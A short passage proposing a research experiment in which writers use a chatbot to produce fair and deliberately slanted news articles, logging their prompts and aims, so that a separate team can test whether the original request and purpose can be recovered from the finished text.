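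Researchers could run a better test with existing kinds of models. They could pay writers to produce both fair and deliberately slanted news articles with a chatbot of their choice. The writers would save every prompt and draft, edit the articles as they normally would, and privately record what they wanted readers to believe. Another team would receive only the final articles and try to recover both the request and the purpose. Some of the articles should be slanted only because the source material was, since investigators are most likely to accuse the wrong person in those cases.
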